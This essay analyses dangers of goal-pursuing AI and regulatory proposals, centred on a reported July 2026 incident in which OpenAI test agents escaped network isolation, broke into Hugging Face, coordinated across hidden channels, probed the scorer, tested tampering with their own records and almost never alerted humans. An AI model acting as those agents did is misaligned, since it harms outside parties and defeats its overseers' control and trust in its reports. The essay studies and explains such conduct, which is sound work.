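Social media companies often rank posts by engagement, such as clicks and replies, as a proxy for what users value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The political posts in the ranked feed were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users didn't prefer them.

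It is less clear whether such feeds change people's attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. This shifted feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months and found no measurable change in polarization, though the users spent much less time on the platforms. Companies can therefore see the benefits of ranking immediately, while detecting harm to users takes careful experiments.

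### Models that design molecules

Narrow scientific models can search very effectively for a protein or a drug, but they produce designs that a person has to make. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that when they set a model that normally avoided toxic molecules to favor them instead, it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours, none of which they made.

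The model's objective matched its users' request, and it could only produce a list. The danger is mainly that people will misuse the list, as they might misuse a broad tool. Restricting who can use the model and who can buy the materials addresses that danger better than changing how the model searches.

### What breadth adds to a goal

A system with broad knowledge has more ways to pursue a goal than the selling program of 2010 or Knight's software had. The selling program couldn't look for another market during the five-second pause, and Knight's software couldn't have persuaded someone to reconnect it. A broader system may find routes outside the domain its developers had in mind, and it can look for another route when somebody blocks one. It can also recognize a safeguard or a person as an obstacle, which can lead it to pursue instrumental goals such as gaining access.

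All of this happened to some extent in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an assigned program by using a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

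Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join the discussion. Persistence is useful on a hard task, but an agent that persists on an impossible one can succeed only in ways that nobody intended.

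### What the agents were after

The investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
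| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. For about 60% of the agents, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or records. OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions online. In both accounts, they were trying to pass the test, not to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

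The attack was also unnecessary. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had developed a cheat for every task within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Their breadth let them anticipate this check, and they went to great lengths to get around it, but OpenAI didn't run one.

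They often recognized that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally held back for ethical reasons. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses. But out of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

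So there is strong evidence that the agents pursued an assigned goal persistently and by means their developers hadn't intended. Evidence that they adopted goals of their own is weaker. The best candidate for such a goal is helping other agents, which nobody had asked them to do. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the rest, but several of these agents believed their own tasks were already lost, so they had little to give up. Another agent canceled a risky experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the experiment might have spoiled its own result.

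Training offers a less mysterious explanation. OpenAI trains models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they generalized this to improvised channels. It also found that training had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program but copied the original instead and got a positive reward. The reward was a proxy for doing the task as intended, and the model got better at earning it in other ways as training went on.

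It is harder to judge how well the agents adapted to correction. After an outage, OpenAI took down the service the agents had been using for messages and fixed the flaws it had found. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents were leaving each other messages in a new way. But OpenAI had trained some of them while the earlier channel was open, so they may have been repeating a habit instead of working around the fix. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some waited or told the others that the route was closed, but activity against OpenAI's own systems continued afterward.

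Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, staff saw agents messaging each other and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19.

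OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were working with reduced safeguards. The company's early experiments suggest that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could make such break-ins over 100 times rarer. If that holds up, much of the danger depends on the instructions and software a model runs with. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, is less reassured and calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

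Two months later OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in internal tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

### The dangers side by side

The entries below are rough judgments based on these cases and on the dangers of broad systems without goals:

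| | Broad, without goals of its own | Narrow, with a goal | Broad, with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | People's requests, and their reactions to answers | A gap between the objective and what people want, or a fault | The same gap, plus means that nobody foresaw |
| Reach | Whatever its users can do | The market, feed or machine it controls | Any system it can find a way into |
| Speed | Usually limited by people | Minutes for trading, years for prices | Days in the July 2026 incident |
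| Warning signs | Suspicious requests, unchecked answers | Strange outputs, but a good score can hide the harm | Attempts to get around limits, which the system may disguise |
| What stops it | People stop asking or stop acting on answers | Disconnecting it or limiting its actions | Closing every route and watching for new ones |

The July agents tried to disguise some of their actions. At least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of such tampering. The agents nearly always said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but the same methods may also fool people.

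### Proposals that turn on the distinction

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that society can manage systems that have one or two of the properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He warns against building systems that are strong in all three. His proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Developers who combine all three would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if no one proved negligence. He also proposes a cap on the computing power used to train and run AI.

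This fits the table, since the broad system with a goal is the hardest to stop. But much of a system's autonomy can come from its scaffold, and regulators who examine only the model would miss that part. The cap on computing avoids this problem because it applies before anyone adds a scaffold. The cap is crude, though, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. Knight's order software would also count as low-risk under Aguirre's scheme, so other rules would have to cover narrow systems with great reach.

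In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that testing cannot show that a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent is safe. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to do harm, the test itself is dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent may notice this and behave well until it has such an opportunity. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents above a certain capability level, which regulators would estimate from the resources used in training.

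The Hugging Face break-in supports half of this argument, because it happened during a test. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests are still useful, since they can reveal that a system is unsafe even if they can't prove one safe. The break-in also raises a problem for a rule based on long-term planning. The agents had only days to work, and many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help. A regulator who looked only for plans lasting years might have allowed them.

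Current laws mention autonomy but seldom make it the deciding factor. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", but its main duties depend on how people use a system, such as in hiring. General-purpose models have duties because of their breadth, and stricter duties if the computing used to train them exceeds a threshold. Regulators can also impose the stricter duties on a model below the threshold, using several criteria that include its level of autonomy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also selects models by computing power, but the catastrophic risks it requires developers to assess include a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

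The US market access rule, under which the SEC penalized Knight, requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market, however sophisticated the program placing the orders is. A similar rule for agents would require checks wherever they connect to money, networks or machinery, and nobody would first have to decide whether an agent had goals. These checks must withstand a system that looks for their weaknesses. OpenAI's network restrictions were checks of this kind, but its agents got past them by exploiting a flaw in a service they were allowed to use.
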